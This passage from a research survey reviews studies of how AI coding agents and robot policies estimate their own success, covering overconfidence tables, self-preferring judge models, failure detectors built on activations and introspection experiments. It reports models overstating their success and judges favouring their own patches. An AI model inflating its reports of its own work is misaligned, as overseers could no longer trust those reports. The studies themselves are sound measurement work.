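Before the work started, Kaddour and colleagues let the estimating agent read and search the code but not run or change it, so that it could not attempt the repair and report the result. Predicting is hard to separate from attempting when problems are short, because a reasoning model can solve a small programming problem in the long hidden text it writes before answering. Barkan and colleagues therefore switched hidden reasoning off when they asked for predictions on one-step problems.

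Researchers ask an agent for its chance of success at set points during its work. Kaddour and colleagues asked after 25%, 50% and 75% of the agent's steps, and Barkan and colleagues asked after every tool call. When researchers ask after the work, the model sees the finished patch and estimates the chance that it is correct.

In most of the experiments, the estimates improved little or not at all, even though the agent had more evidence at each later point.

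### A hundred software repairs

Kaddour and colleagues drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software problems whose solutions change 107 lines in four files on average. Agents built on three models attempted the tasks, and the same models then estimated the chances of success. The table gives the average estimates and the AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
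|---|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Mean confidence before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Mean confidence after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Mean confidence after a search for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after a search for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

On the planner's scale, these errors turn a negative value into a positive one. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the stated 73% gives +0.46, while the true 35% gives −0.30. A dispatcher paid by the dollar contract would expect to gain 46 cents per task but would lose 30 cents on average. The corresponding values for estimates made after the work are +0.54 stated and −0.56 true for Gemini, and +0.22 stated and −0.46 true for Claude.

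The estimates were also too high more often than too low. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates on failed tasks were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates on successful tasks were below 30%. Using several models did not help much. Before starting work, all three models predicted the same result on 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

The estimates also ranked the tasks poorly. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the AUROC was 0.62 before the work (95% interval 0.50 to 0.75) and 0.58 after it (0.46 to 0.70). For Claude, it was 0.64 before (0.49 to 0.78) and 0.55 after (0.42 to 0.67). All three models did slightly better before the work, but none of the differences is statistically significant. With only 22 to 35 successes per model, the intervals range from about chance to a fairly useful score. The experiment therefore gives little evidence that asking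 early is better, and none that seeing the finished patch helps.

Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking patch draws attention away from the difficulty of the task. One task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the work began, the estimated chance of success was 45%, and the main risk given was that the agent would need to know an exact identifier it could not look up. After the patch was written, the estimate rose to 82% because the logic seemed sound, but the patch failed.

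Confidence fell as the agents worked, but the drop gave almost no indication of which tasks would fail. Claude's average estimate went from 58% a quarter of the way through to 37% at the halfway point and 17% at three quarters, which is below its true success rate. GPT-5.2-Codex's went from 67% to 47%. Average confidence on the tasks that eventually succeeded stayed within five points of the average on the tasks that failed. Claude's confidence dropped more on its successes (46 points) than on its failures (38 points). A supervisor who stopped every run when confidence fell would have cancelled runs that were going to succeed along with those that were going to fail. Gemini was a partial exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 between the first and second checkpoints.

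In the remaining variant, the prompt told the reviewing agent to look for bugs and then give an estimate, instead of asking whether the patch was correct. On a task about a missing identifier in a library catalogue, the ordinary reviewer gave a one-line patch an 85% chance of being correct. The bug-hunting reviewer found that a later function would still drop the identifier and gave the patch 25%. This patch failed too. Across the 100 tasks, the new prompt reduced the expected calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. It also raised the cost per estimate from $0.23 to $0.52.

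For GPT-5.2-Codex, the gain came only from a general drop in confidence. Kaddour and colleagues compared successful with failed tasks and found that its confidence fell by 11 points in one group and 12 in the other. A correction based on recorded results could lower the estimates just as well. Gemini's confidence fell by 18 points on failed tasks and 5 on successful ones, and Claude's by 16 and 8. Larger drops on failed tasks would make the estimates better at ranking tasks by chance of success, but neither model's difference between the two groups is statistically significant.

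### A second copy as the judge

In this experiment, a second instance of the same model estimates the chance of success, so the experiment measures how a model assesses another instance's work. This hardly matters before the work starts, since neither instance has done anything yet. During and after the work, the working agent has a record of everything it tried, while the second instance has only what the researchers pass on.

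A second instance might also favour patches that resemble its own. Kaddour and colleagues tested this on 25 tasks by having GPT and Gemini judge their own and each other's patches. The GPT judge favoured its own patches, giving them an average of 74% and Gemini's 51%. The Gemini judge also favoured GPT's patches, giving them 91% and its own 72%. Some of the difference may reflect real quality, because the GPT model had the higher success rate on the full set. All four averages were much too high, which self-preference can't explain.

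Barkan and colleagues gave ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, another collection of real software faults, with a limit of 70 tool calls per task. In a status message after every call, they asked the agent itself how likely it was to resolve the fault with its remaining calls. After the agent submitted its patch, they asked how likely it was that the fault was fixed.

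All ten models were overconfident, and only OpenAI's GPT-4o became much less so as the work went on. The confidence of every Claude Sonnet model rose, whereas confidence fell in Kaddour's experiment. The working agent may rate its own progress higher than an outside instance does, but the two studies also used different models, tasks and prompts, so comparing them can't explain the contrast.

For four of the ten models, the final estimate separated successes from failures significantly better than the first. The Sonnet models' AUROC improved in the early steps because their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve. Their confidence then gradually rose on the tasks they failed too, and their AUROC fell below its initial value. Models with hidden reasoning separated successes from failures no better than models without it.

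Estimates made during the work are also easy to misread, as Hathidara explains in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026). A step's confidence can be higher in a successful run because the task is easy, because this attempt is going well, or because the run is near its end. Only the second gives a supervisor information about the attempt in progress. Hathidara had a small agent built on Qwen2.5-7B state its confidence at each step in three simulated environments. Before any special training, the AUROC of its stated confidence was 0.517, 0.578 and 0.462. A formula that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output scored 0.787, 0.855 and 0.799, probably because failing agents tend to wander until they run out of steps.

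### Contracts that penalise failure

In two simpler experiments, Barkan and colleagues used BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python problems that a model can answer in one step. They first asked each model for its chance of solving each problem, and separately had it attempt the problem. Every model they tested overestimated its success rate, though most ranked the problems better than chance. Overconfidence fell steadily as general ability rose among the Claude models, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

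They then offered the models the dollar contracts described above. Each contract was for one Python problem, and the model stated its likelihood of success and accepted or declined. Each model received nine contracts in a row and could see the results of the ones it had accepted. The researchers chose the problems so that a model had an even chance of solving each one. Accepting everything would earn nothing on average, and a model with perfect foresight would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

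OpenAI's GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates after failures, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to decline more often, and by the fifth contract it was accepting about half of the offers, which is the ideal share. Its ranking of the problems did not improve, but its profit rose because being more selective let it use the ranking it already had. Every model's average stated likelihood of success stayed above 50% throughout, even though the conversation included its repeated failures.

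Barkan and colleagues also checked whether the models acted on their stated chances of success. In nearly all cases, the models accepted contracts whose stated chance was above some threshold and declined the rest. The models' poor choices therefore came mainly from estimates that were too high.

### Similar confidence, different ability

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compared small and large models on terminal tasks, in which an agent configures systems or repairs files by typing commands. The large model was GLM-5.2, with 744 billion parameters. The small ones were Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B, which is Qwen3.5-9B with further training on terminal tasks. The researchers gave each model only the task description, collected five estimates of its chance of success and averaged them. To measure the actual success rate, they ran 32 separate attempts at every task and graded each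 one.

| Model | True success, TBLite (100 tasks) | Overconfidence | True success, Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89 tasks) | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 13 points | 62% | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 22 points | 32% | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 38 points | 22% | 41 points |

Suvarna and colleagues conclude that small models are worse at judging their own chances. The table also supports the more modest conclusion that most of the difference in overconfidence between GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B comes from their difference in ability. Its figures imply an average stated confidence on TBLite of about 86% for GLM-5.2, 77% for Tmax-9B and 80% for Qwen3.5-9B. GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B are only six points apart in confidence but about 30 points apart in actual success. On a Terminal-Bench task called token-auth-websocket, both models estimated an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2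 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

The models' estimates reflected difficulty to some extent. All three models lowered their estimates on the harder benchmark by nearly as much as their success rates fell. Qwen3.5-9B also estimated only an 18% chance of success on a task it solved once in 32 attempts.

A model that always gives high estimates will look well calibrated on work it usually gets right, so a low calibration error on easy questions is weak evidence of how the same model will rate its chances on long tasks. On single questions, *ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports a calibration error of 0.141 for Claude Opus 4.5, which answered about 75% correctly. In Kaddour's experiment, the same model succeeded on 27% of the tasks, and the estimates it gave after the work had a calibration error of 0.37.

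### Models released since mid-2026

Overconfidence persists in newer models, but its size varies a lot between developers and tasks. Studies of these models use different tasks and prompts from those Kaddour and colleagues used, so they can't show how much any developer has improved since then.

The largest gap between predicted and actual success comes from mathematics. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of resolving in one or two sessions. After an audit removed 13, the model's average stated probability for the other 87 was 61.7%. It resolved nine, or 10.3%. On the planner's scale, the prediction was +0.23 and the result was −0.79.

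The gap probably exaggerates the model's ordinary overconfidence, because choosing the problems with the highest estimates tends to select those the model has overestimated. The estimates still ranked the problems fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model resolved four of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or more, and five of the other 70. But the ranking result rests on nine successes, and these aren't all independent, because five came from two groups of closely linked problems.

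*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that when GPT-5.6 Sol answered questions with tools, it gave nearly all its answers a confidence of about 98% and was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the standard condition and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, found a similar split between developers in a preliminary study. Agents had to rebuild a program from its compiled version and documentation, then rate the result from 0 to 100 without seeing the hidden tests. Because the rating is a forecast of the share of tests passed, it is closer than a probability of success to the graded result that the outcome score uses. The older models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, rated their work about 20 points too high on average. Among the newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol still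 overrated its work, with ratings in the mid-90s on several runs that scored below 50%, while Claude Opus 5 usually underrated its own, typically by more than 10 points.

Opus 5's modest self-ratings may be partly due to its high scores. It passed about 97% of the tests, so its ratings had little room to be too high. On the one hard case that Ofengenden and Andriushchenko describe, a reimplementation of the PHP programming language, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both guessed around 70% but scored 7% and 14.5%, respectively.

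The newest models are also weak at judging finished patches. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) reports how often each model, acting as a reviewer, accepts wrong patches and rejects correct ones. The share of correct patches accepted minus the share of wrong patches accepted gives a score that is zero for a reviewer who guesses.

Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 95% of the wrong patches and scored 0.03. Opus 5 accepted 89% and scored 0.08, and Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, accepted 77% and scored 0.15. That is a real improvement, but on only one test. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra accepted only 40% of the wrong patches, but it also rejected 58% of the correct ones and scored 0.01. GPT-5.6 accepted 55% of the wrong patches and scored 0.04, so Astra is stricter but no better at telling correct patches from wrong ones. These scores convert to an AUROC of about 0.58 for Opus 5.5 and 0.51 for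 Astra, both in the range that Kaddour and colleagues found for reviews of finished work.

One reason may be that agents rely on their own tests, which are poor evidence. *FeatureArc* (2026) studied coding agents, including Opus 5.5, that build a program in stages. In groups where some final self-tests passed and others failed, the code met the hidden tests 52.9% of the time after a pass and 47.9% after a failure. A passing self-test would therefore justify only about five percentage points more confidence than a failing one.

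### Counting real attempts

Another way to estimate an agent's chance of success, without asking the agent, is to run it several times on the same task and count the successes. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives each task i its own success probability ρᵢ and treats each attempt as an independent draw with that probability. The share of successes in K attempts estimates ρᵢ with a standard error of √(ρᵢ(1 − ρᵢ)/K). When ρᵢ = 0.5, the standard error is 18 percentage points after 8 attempts and 9 points after 32.

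With the estimate, a user can also work out things that a single stated probability leaves vague. If an agent succeeds 35% of the time on a task, the chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds is 82%, and the chance that all four succeed is 1.5%. The first figure matters to a user who can retry and check the results, and the second to one who needs the same job done correctly every time.

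These attempts are rollouts in the real environment, so the outcome score applies to them directly. Qwen3.5-9B's estimate of 88% on the token-auth-websocket task would give a score of +0.76. Its 32 failures give −1, though they do not prove that success is impossible. According to *REIN* (2026), if an agent fails all K attempts, its success probability could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/K) at the 95% confidence level. That limit is 31% after 8 failures, 17% after 16, 9% after 32 and 4.6% after 64. Qwen3.5-9B's outcome score could therefore be as high as −0.82, which is still a clear reason not to give it the task.

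The record does not show why the agent failed. *Agentic Self-Awareness* separates whether a task can be done at all from whether a given agent can do it. Its example of an impossible task is recovering eleven records when only five ever existed, which more attempts will not fix. In the token-auth-websocket case, GLM-5.2 succeeded 26 times, so the task was possible and the failures were due to the smaller model.

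The method's first drawback is the computation it needs, which grows roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. In Kaddour's experiment, one attempt could take up to about 15 minutes, so 32 attempts at one task could take up to about eight hours of agent time. An ordinary estimate from a reviewing agent cost 23 cents.

Repeated sampling also requires a way to grade the answers. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) uses the share of correct answers in K samples as an unbiased estimate of a model's success probability, but only as a training target, because the correct answer isn't available when the model has to decide. Software with a good set of tests is an exception, because the tests can grade the samples.

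Without a grader, the agent has to judge its own attempts, and its results are again limited by how well it judges. Suvarna and colleagues took 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B at each TBLite task, had models score them, and kept the attempt with the highest score. A randomly chosen attempt was correct 42% of the time, and a perfect judge would have chosen a correct one 85% of the time. Choosing by Qwen3.5-9B's own scores gave a correct attempt 54% of the time, and choosing by GLM-5.2's scores did so 65% of the time. Scores given after the work therefore help identify successful attempts at the same task, but even the larger model achieved only about half of the possible gain over random choice. On one task, Qwen3.5-9B scored 31 of its 32 attempts as successes, but only one had succeeded.

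Repeated attempts are best suited to recurring jobs, such as a nightly data import, where one batch of trial runs can inform hundreds of later runs. They are also a way to check stated confidence, as Suvarna and colleagues did.

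## Confidence signals inside the network

FaMSeC draws on quantities that a planner already produces while solving a problem. A neural network also produces by-products as it runs. It assigns a probability to each output it could choose, and its layers pass along long lists of numbers, called activations or hidden states, that people normally ignore. If the network picks at random among its likelier outputs, a user can also run it several times on the same input and see how much the outputs differ. None of these signals is itself an estimate of success, so researchers have to test whether each one varies with success.

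Sequeira, Hostetler and Gervasio (2022), in *Global and Local Analysis of Interestingness for Competency-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built something close to FaMSeC for learned policies. Their agent commanded troops in a scenario of the video game StarCraft II. Reinforcement learning had given it a probability for each action and an estimate of V(s), the same expected future reward that the truck's planner calculates. At every step of a run they computed five measures, each scaled to lie between about −1 and 1:

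- Value is V(s), rescaled by the range seen in all recorded runs.
- Goal conduciveness is the speed at which V(s) is rising or falling.
- Incongruity is rₜ + γV(sₜ) − V(sₜ₋₁), the gap between what the agent expected and what it got.
- Confidence is 1 − 2J, where J is 0 if one action has all the probability and 1 if all actions are equally likely.
- Riskiness is 2(p₁ − p₂) − 1, where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the two likeliest actions.

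If an agent has four actions with probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, its confidence is −0.36 and its riskiness is 0.2. Both are computed from the same probabilities, and Sequeira and colleagues expect them to be similar most of the time. The other three measures all depend on the value estimate V(s), so a bad estimate would distort all three. The five measures therefore draw on roughly two sources of information, and none uses an outside standard. A robot policy that learned by copying human demonstrations usually has no value estimate, which leaves only the measures based on action probabilities.

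### Token probabilities and repeated samples

The robot foundation policies discussed earlier are usually called vision-language-action models (VLAs). Some, including OpenVLA, output a movement as a short string of tokens, the units in which language models process text. OpenVLA outputs seven tokens per movement, which set the position, orientation and grip of the robot's hand. For each of the seven, it assigns a probability to every possible token and picks the most likely one.

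Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, used the average of those seven top probabilities as the policy's confidence. The average is easy to compute but can hide one uncertain token. If six tokens have a probability of 0.95 and the seventh has 0.30, the confidence is still 0.86, yet one badly chosen rotation can knock over a glass.

The probability also concerns only the next movement, while the user wants to know about the whole job. Zollo and Zemel expect the two to be linked because a policy in a familiar situation tends both to be sure of its next movement and to succeed. They tested this with four VLAs on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of household tasks, running 500 trials for each model on each task group. For OpenVLA and MolmoAct, confidence before the first movement was better calibrated on task groups where the model succeeded more often.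 The trend was less clear for UniVLA and NORA. Zollo and Zemel suggest that those models' tokens stand for compressed codes, so their probabilities have less to do with success.

Calibration improved sharply during the first half of a task and then levelled off or got worse. The late decline shows that the signal doesn't capture whether the task can still succeed. A robot that has knocked over a bottle can be very sure of its next movement because that movement is obvious, even though the task has failed. Averaging confidence over all the steps so far gave failed runs lower values than successful ones, but the values on failed runs were still far too high.

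Rewording the instruction was a simple way to improve calibration. Zollo and Zemel had a language model write 20 versions of each instruction ("grab the mug" for "pick up the coffee cup"), then averaged the confidence computed for each, while the robot carried out the original. One standard measure of calibration error fell in all six settings they tried, by up to about 40% for OpenVLA. They also found that some of the seven movement dimensions were overconfident and others underconfident, and proposed fitting a separate correction for each. They worked entirely in simulation because running enough real trials to measure calibration properly would have cost too much.

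Language-model researchers often prefer to sample several answers, group them by meaning, and compute the entropy of the groups. With ten samples, the entropy is 0 if all ten agree and about 2.3 if all ten differ. Unlike counting successful attempts, this needs no grader, but it measures consistency rather than correctness. A model that has learned something false about a library can give the same wrong answer ten times. Sampling is also awkward for long agent tasks. Sampling whole runs means repeating the entire task, and sampling only the next command can exaggerate the doubt, because reading the tests first and reading the code first may be equally good ways to start.

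In *SAFE*, Gu and colleagues (2025) adapted both approaches to robots and compared them with signals from the activations. For sampling, they drew ten movements from the policy at each step and measured their spread. They also tried STAC. Many VLAs plan several movements ahead, carry out the first few and plan again. Successive plans should agree where they overlap, and STAC measures how far they differ. The table gives the AUROC for telling failed runs from successful ones on tasks held out from training.

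| Signal | OpenVLA, LIBERO | π0-FAST, LIBERO | π0, LIBERO | π0 reproduction, SimplerEnv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least likely token in the movement | 0.54 | 0.69 | – | – |
| Spread of ten sampled movements | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Disagreement between successive plans | – | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Distance to stored activations | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Small network trained on activations | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.85 |

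A dash means that the method does not apply. For example, π0 has no token probabilities because it does not output tokens. The token signal was close to chance for OpenVLA, although Zollo and Zemel found that OpenVLA's calibration improved where it succeeded more often. Both results can hold because a policy's average confidence can be close to its success rate even if it is as confident in its failures as in its successes, like agent A in the earlier ten-task example.

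Sampling did better than token probabilities but slowed the policies down. Drawing ten samples instead of one took π0 about 1.5 times as long and π0-FAST 2.2 times as long. The detectors trained on activations added less than a millisecond.

### Training a failure detector

The detector in the last row of the table is a small network attached to a policy that stays unchanged. Gu and colleagues built it as follows:

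1. They ran the policy on a set of tasks and saved the activations of its last layer at every step.
2. They labelled each rollout as a success or a failure, without marking when it went wrong.
3. They trained the small network to turn the activations at each step into a number between 0 and 1. The failure score is the running total of these numbers, and training pushed it up on failed rollouts and down on successful ones.
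4. They computed the scores of further successful rollouts, which the training had not used, and took the average score at each moment.
5. They drew an upper limit above that average, at a height that would contain nearly all of these successful runs from start to finish.
6. During a new run, the detector raises an alarm the first time the score crosses the limit.

Steps 4 and 5 are a version of conformal prediction, applied to a whole curve instead of a single forecast error. If the user accepts a false-alarm rate of 10%, a new successful run has at most a 10% chance of ever crossing the limit, provided it resembles the runs used to set the limit. The procedure does not guarantee that the detector will catch any given share of failures.

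In LIBERO, a successful run stops when the task is done, and a failed one continues until time runs out. A detector that only counted steps would therefore look perfect. A similar problem affected the language-model agents, where Hathidara's formula based on step number beat an agent's stated confidence. Gu and colleagues avoided the problem by scoring all runs of a task at the length of its shortest run.

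Averaged over the four simulated settings, the trained detector had an AUROC of 0.81 on the tasks it was trained on and 0.78 on new ones. Comparing activations with stored examples from failed and successful runs, without training a detector, scored 0.81 and 0.74. So most of the information is already in the activations, and training mainly helps the detector work on new tasks.

Training a detector on failures requires robots to fail, and the detector may miss kinds of failure it has never seen. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, trained theirs only on successful demonstrations. Their best score measures how unusual the robot's current observation is compared with the demonstrations, and an alarm is raised when it crosses a time-varying limit, as before. On four simulated tasks and two real ones, folding a towel and cleaning up a spill, the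 best scoring method in each setting reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged) of about 76% in simulation and 74% on the robot. These averages are optimistic because the best method was picked after the results were known. They also found that STAC, at its recommended 256 samples, took 1.45 seconds per step, against about 0.04 for their score. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) also uses no failure data, and raises an alarm if either the activations look unfamiliar or successive plans disagree.

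### New tasks and changed rooms

The simulated results do not carry over well to real robots. Gu and colleagues collected 30 successes and 30 failures on each of 13 real tasks, such as closing a drawer or unfolding a cloth, and held out three tasks at a time. No method they tried had an AUROC above 0.64 on the held-out tasks. In simulation, a policy's failures tended to produce similar activations across tasks because the arm usually failed in the same way, by moving erratically out of view. The real tasks and their failures were more varied, and the activations of failed and successful runs overlapped.

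The limit on false alarms is also less reliable on new tasks. In three of the five settings that Gu and colleagues tested, false alarms on held-out tasks were more frequent than the procedure allows. Xu and colleagues saw a larger effect with real robots. They set the alarm threshold using ordinary towels, then gave the robot a crumpled towel next to a blue spatula, or a green towel when it had trained on white and grey ones. With most of their methods, the alarm went off on nearly every run in at least some of these conditions, including the successful runs. Setting a new threshold from successful runs in the changed conditions helped, but this requires collecting those runs first.

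*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) collected such variations deliberately by adding irrelevant objects to the scene or rewording the instruction, then running the policy again. The new runs were used both to train the detector and to set the limit. This raised the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that were right with the share of failures caught, in all four settings. For π0 on a real robot it went from 0.41 to 0.54, but a detector that always raised the alarm would have scored 0.73, because more than half of those runs failed. For π0-FAST on the same robot, the improved detector scored 0.81 and constant alarm 0.77. On the real robot, the improved detector was therefore at best slightly more useful than a constant alarm by this measure.

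Other groups have responded by changing the signal. *Tri-Info* (2026) reports a detector that kept its accuracy when moved between robots and from simulation to a real arm, which none of the methods it was compared with did consistently. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) argues that detectors trained on labelled failures transfer poorly from one kind of disturbance to another, and instead uses the policy's internal representation of task progress. Each group chose its own tests and baselines, so it would take a shared set of real tasks to tell whether either signal is more robust.

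### How early the alarm comes

An AUROC over whole rollouts gives equal credit to an alarm before the failure and one after it. Training on whole-rollout labels makes the timing of alarms worse. If a robot works normally for 20 seconds and then drops a cup, a detector trained this way learns to treat those 20 seconds as failure too. Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) argue in *FailureSpot* that this is why such detectors raise alarms too early or too late. They first trained their detector on rough signs of failure that need no human labels, such as inconsistent plans and an arm that hardly moves. A person then marked the moment of failure, but only in the rollouts where the detector was least sure.

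In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) wanted to detect mistakes before they happened. From each failed run, they trained their detector only on activations from before the mistake, reasoning that activations recorded after a robot drops a cup would only teach the detector to recognize a dropped cup. Their measure counts an alarm only if it comes no later than the failure, and considers only false-alarm rates up to 40%. A perfect detector scores 1, and one that flagged successes and failures equally often would score at most 0.20.

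| Tasks held out | Podolinsky's detector | Gu's detector (recurrent version) |
|---|---|---|
| New tasks in LIBERO-X, a larger benchmark | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| New combinations of familiar elements | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| An entirely new skill, such as stacking | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| A new task on a real robot | 0.26 | 0.25 |

Training on the lead-up helped most where the tasks were least familiar. But both detectors scored above 0.60 in LIBERO-X on tasks they had trained on, so much of the early warning disappears on new tasks, and almost all of it on a new real task. A language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, determined the failure times from the videos. If it placed a mistake a second too late, some late alarms counted as early ones.

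Podolinsky and colleagues also set the limit differently, looking for thresholds that would keep false alarms below a chosen rate α and catch at least a share β of failures in advance. If no threshold could do both with enough certainty, the method gave none, which happened in four to seven of 14 runs, depending on the target. On familiar tasks, the target rates held in every run where it gave a threshold. On unfamiliar tasks, the false-alarm rate stayed below α in 40% to 86% of those runs, compared with at most 21% for the older methods.

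Controlling both rates lets a user work out what an alarm is worth. If a fraction f of all runs fail, the share of alarms that are real is at least

fβ / (fβ + (1 − f)α)

Suppose the detector catches 60% of failures and falsely flags 20% of successes. If the robot fails three times in ten, at least 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.14), or 56%, of alarms are real. If it fails one time in ten, the guaranteed share drops to 25%, even though the detector's error rates are the same. A supervisor who has to walk over and check each alarm could then find up to three in four false, and might start to ignore them.

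### What a stated confidence rests on

Token probabilities and failure detectors are measurements that someone else takes of a network, whereas a language model states its own confidence. It is unclear what that stated number is based on. The same 70% could depend on an internal state that tracks the model's chance of success, or it could be a guess that an outside reader would also make from the task, knowing that long tasks often fail and tidy patches usually work.

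Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026), in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning*, argue that a model's stated confidence is just more generated text, and that models learn from text how people express confidence, not how often they are right. They also cite evidence that a model's written explanation can misrepresent what drove its answer. They report no experiment of their own, and all three are affiliated with a company that builds the kind of system they recommend instead. Their argument also leaves open which activations a stated confidence depends on, since every word a model writes depends on its activations.

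Experiments can separate the two possibilities by comparing the model with an outside reader who has the same information about its behaviour, or by changing the activations while keeping the text the same.

In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues trained a language model to answer questions about its own behaviour in imagined situations, such as which of two options it would choose. They then trained a different model, the outside reader, on records of the first model's actual behaviour and asked it the same questions. The first model predicted its own behaviour better than the outside reader did, even when the outside reader was more capable, which suggests it had some knowledge of itself that the records did not contain. The advantage appeared only on simple questions with short answers, not on longer outputs. Predicting an answer is also easier than predicting whether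 it is correct. A model can predict its answer by working out what it would say, but that doesn't show whether the answer is right.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic identified the activation pattern associated with a concept, added it to a model's activations during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials, and it almost never reported an injection when he had added nothing. In another test, he placed an out-of-place word at the start of the model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model usually called the word an accident, but it accepted the word as its own more often when he also added the matching concept to the activations that came before it.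 The text was the same in both conditions, so the difference in answers came from the activations.

These results suggest that self-reports sometimes depend on internal states, but they are far from providing a usable measure of confidence. Lindsey used a strong, artificial signal for a single concept, and the model still missed it four times out of five. An agent's chance of failing at a software repair may not produce such a distinct signal.

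The agent experiments give little sign that models have useful private information about their own attempts. When Suvarna and colleagues had models pick the best of Qwen3.5-9B's attempts, the larger GLM-5.2 chose better than Qwen3.5-9B itself. If the smaller model had such information, it helped less than the larger model's skill at reading the attempts. This is weaker evidence than Binder's, since the judges differed in ability and the attempts were already finished.

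A model's hidden activations may contain information that its stated confidence omits. Gu and colleagues modeled their robot failure detector on earlier work that trains classifiers on a language model's activations to distinguish true answers from invented ones. Their OpenVLA results show this gap in a robot policy, where a small network reading the activations had an AUROC of 0.73 and the policy's own token probabilities had 0.54. For a language-model agent, an informative experiment would compare its stated confidence, a classifier trained on its activations, and an outside model of similar ability that is given only the text, all on the same tasks. If the classifier did clearly better than the other two, the activations would contain information that the agent doesn't report, and training might fix that. If the outside model did as well as the other two, the agent would have little private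 information to report.

A classifier of this kind needs access to the model's activations, which the companies that sell the largest models do not normally provide. Users of a paid interface can ask for a confidence estimate or sample several answers, and in some cases can see token probabilities.

### No cause and no margin

Nearly all of these signals are a single number for failure, so when an alarm stops a robot, its supervisor does not learn why.

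Podolinsky and colleagues have gone furthest towards supplying a cause. Their detector also predicts which of ten kinds of failure is coming, such as a missed grasp or a lack of progress. On unfamiliar tasks, its accuracy (averaged over the kinds of failure) was up to 79% better than always naming the most common kind. If all ten kinds occur, always naming one of them has an average accuracy of 10%, so the detector's was only about 18% at best. With three guesses, it reached at most about 43% on the same assumption, against 30% for always making the same three guesses. The categories also describe what goes wrong in the world, not which part of the agent is at fault. A missed grasp can result from poor vision, a poor choice of movement or an instruction that named the wrong object.

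A margin over a standard is missing for a different reason. Gu's detector was trained on rollouts labeled as successes or failures, so the labels already contain the standard. If a supervisor who used to accept a cup anywhere on the shelf now wants it there within 20 seconds, the score still refers to the old rule. With a planner, the evaluator can change z* in the formula and recompute the score from the same rollouts. With the detector, someone has to relabel the rollouts and retrain it, and the new score still reflects only pass or fail.

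In Xu and colleagues' towel-folding experiments, some of the successful runs that set off false alarms were slow and jerky, and they suggest that these perhaps ought to count as failures. Whether they should depends on what the user wants. A hospital might reject a jerky fold that a laundry might accept, but the detector has no setting for this. The progress signal in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* could help because it estimates how much of the task is done. An evaluator could set a standard such as "80% done after a minute" and measure how far ahead or behind the robot is, although a robot that finishes early may not have folded the towel well.

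Most of these signals also arrive too late for the dispatcher, who has to decide before the job begins. A detector needs activations from the run in progress, and Gu's score accumulates evidence with every step. The closest substitute is the confidence Zollo and Zemel measured before the first movement. It still requires the robot to be in place with its camera on, and it was less well calibrated than the confidence measured halfway through the task.

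## Using recorded results to correct an agent's confidence

FaMSeC's past-experience score reflects what earlier attempts suggest about the next one. Israelsen and colleagues keep it separate from the scores for model validity and solver quality because those assess the model and the solver individually, whereas a finished run tests both together in the real world. Past runs can also reveal things the designers never put into the model. In one of Israelsen and colleagues' examples, a motorcycle gang chases a delivery truck, and high fuel prices lead the gang either to give up after a few steps or to wait in ambush where escape is difficult. The truck's model includes neither tactic. But if the truck has met these tactics while delivering other cargo, or another company's trucks have, the score could lower confidence in a run that does well in the planner's own simulations.

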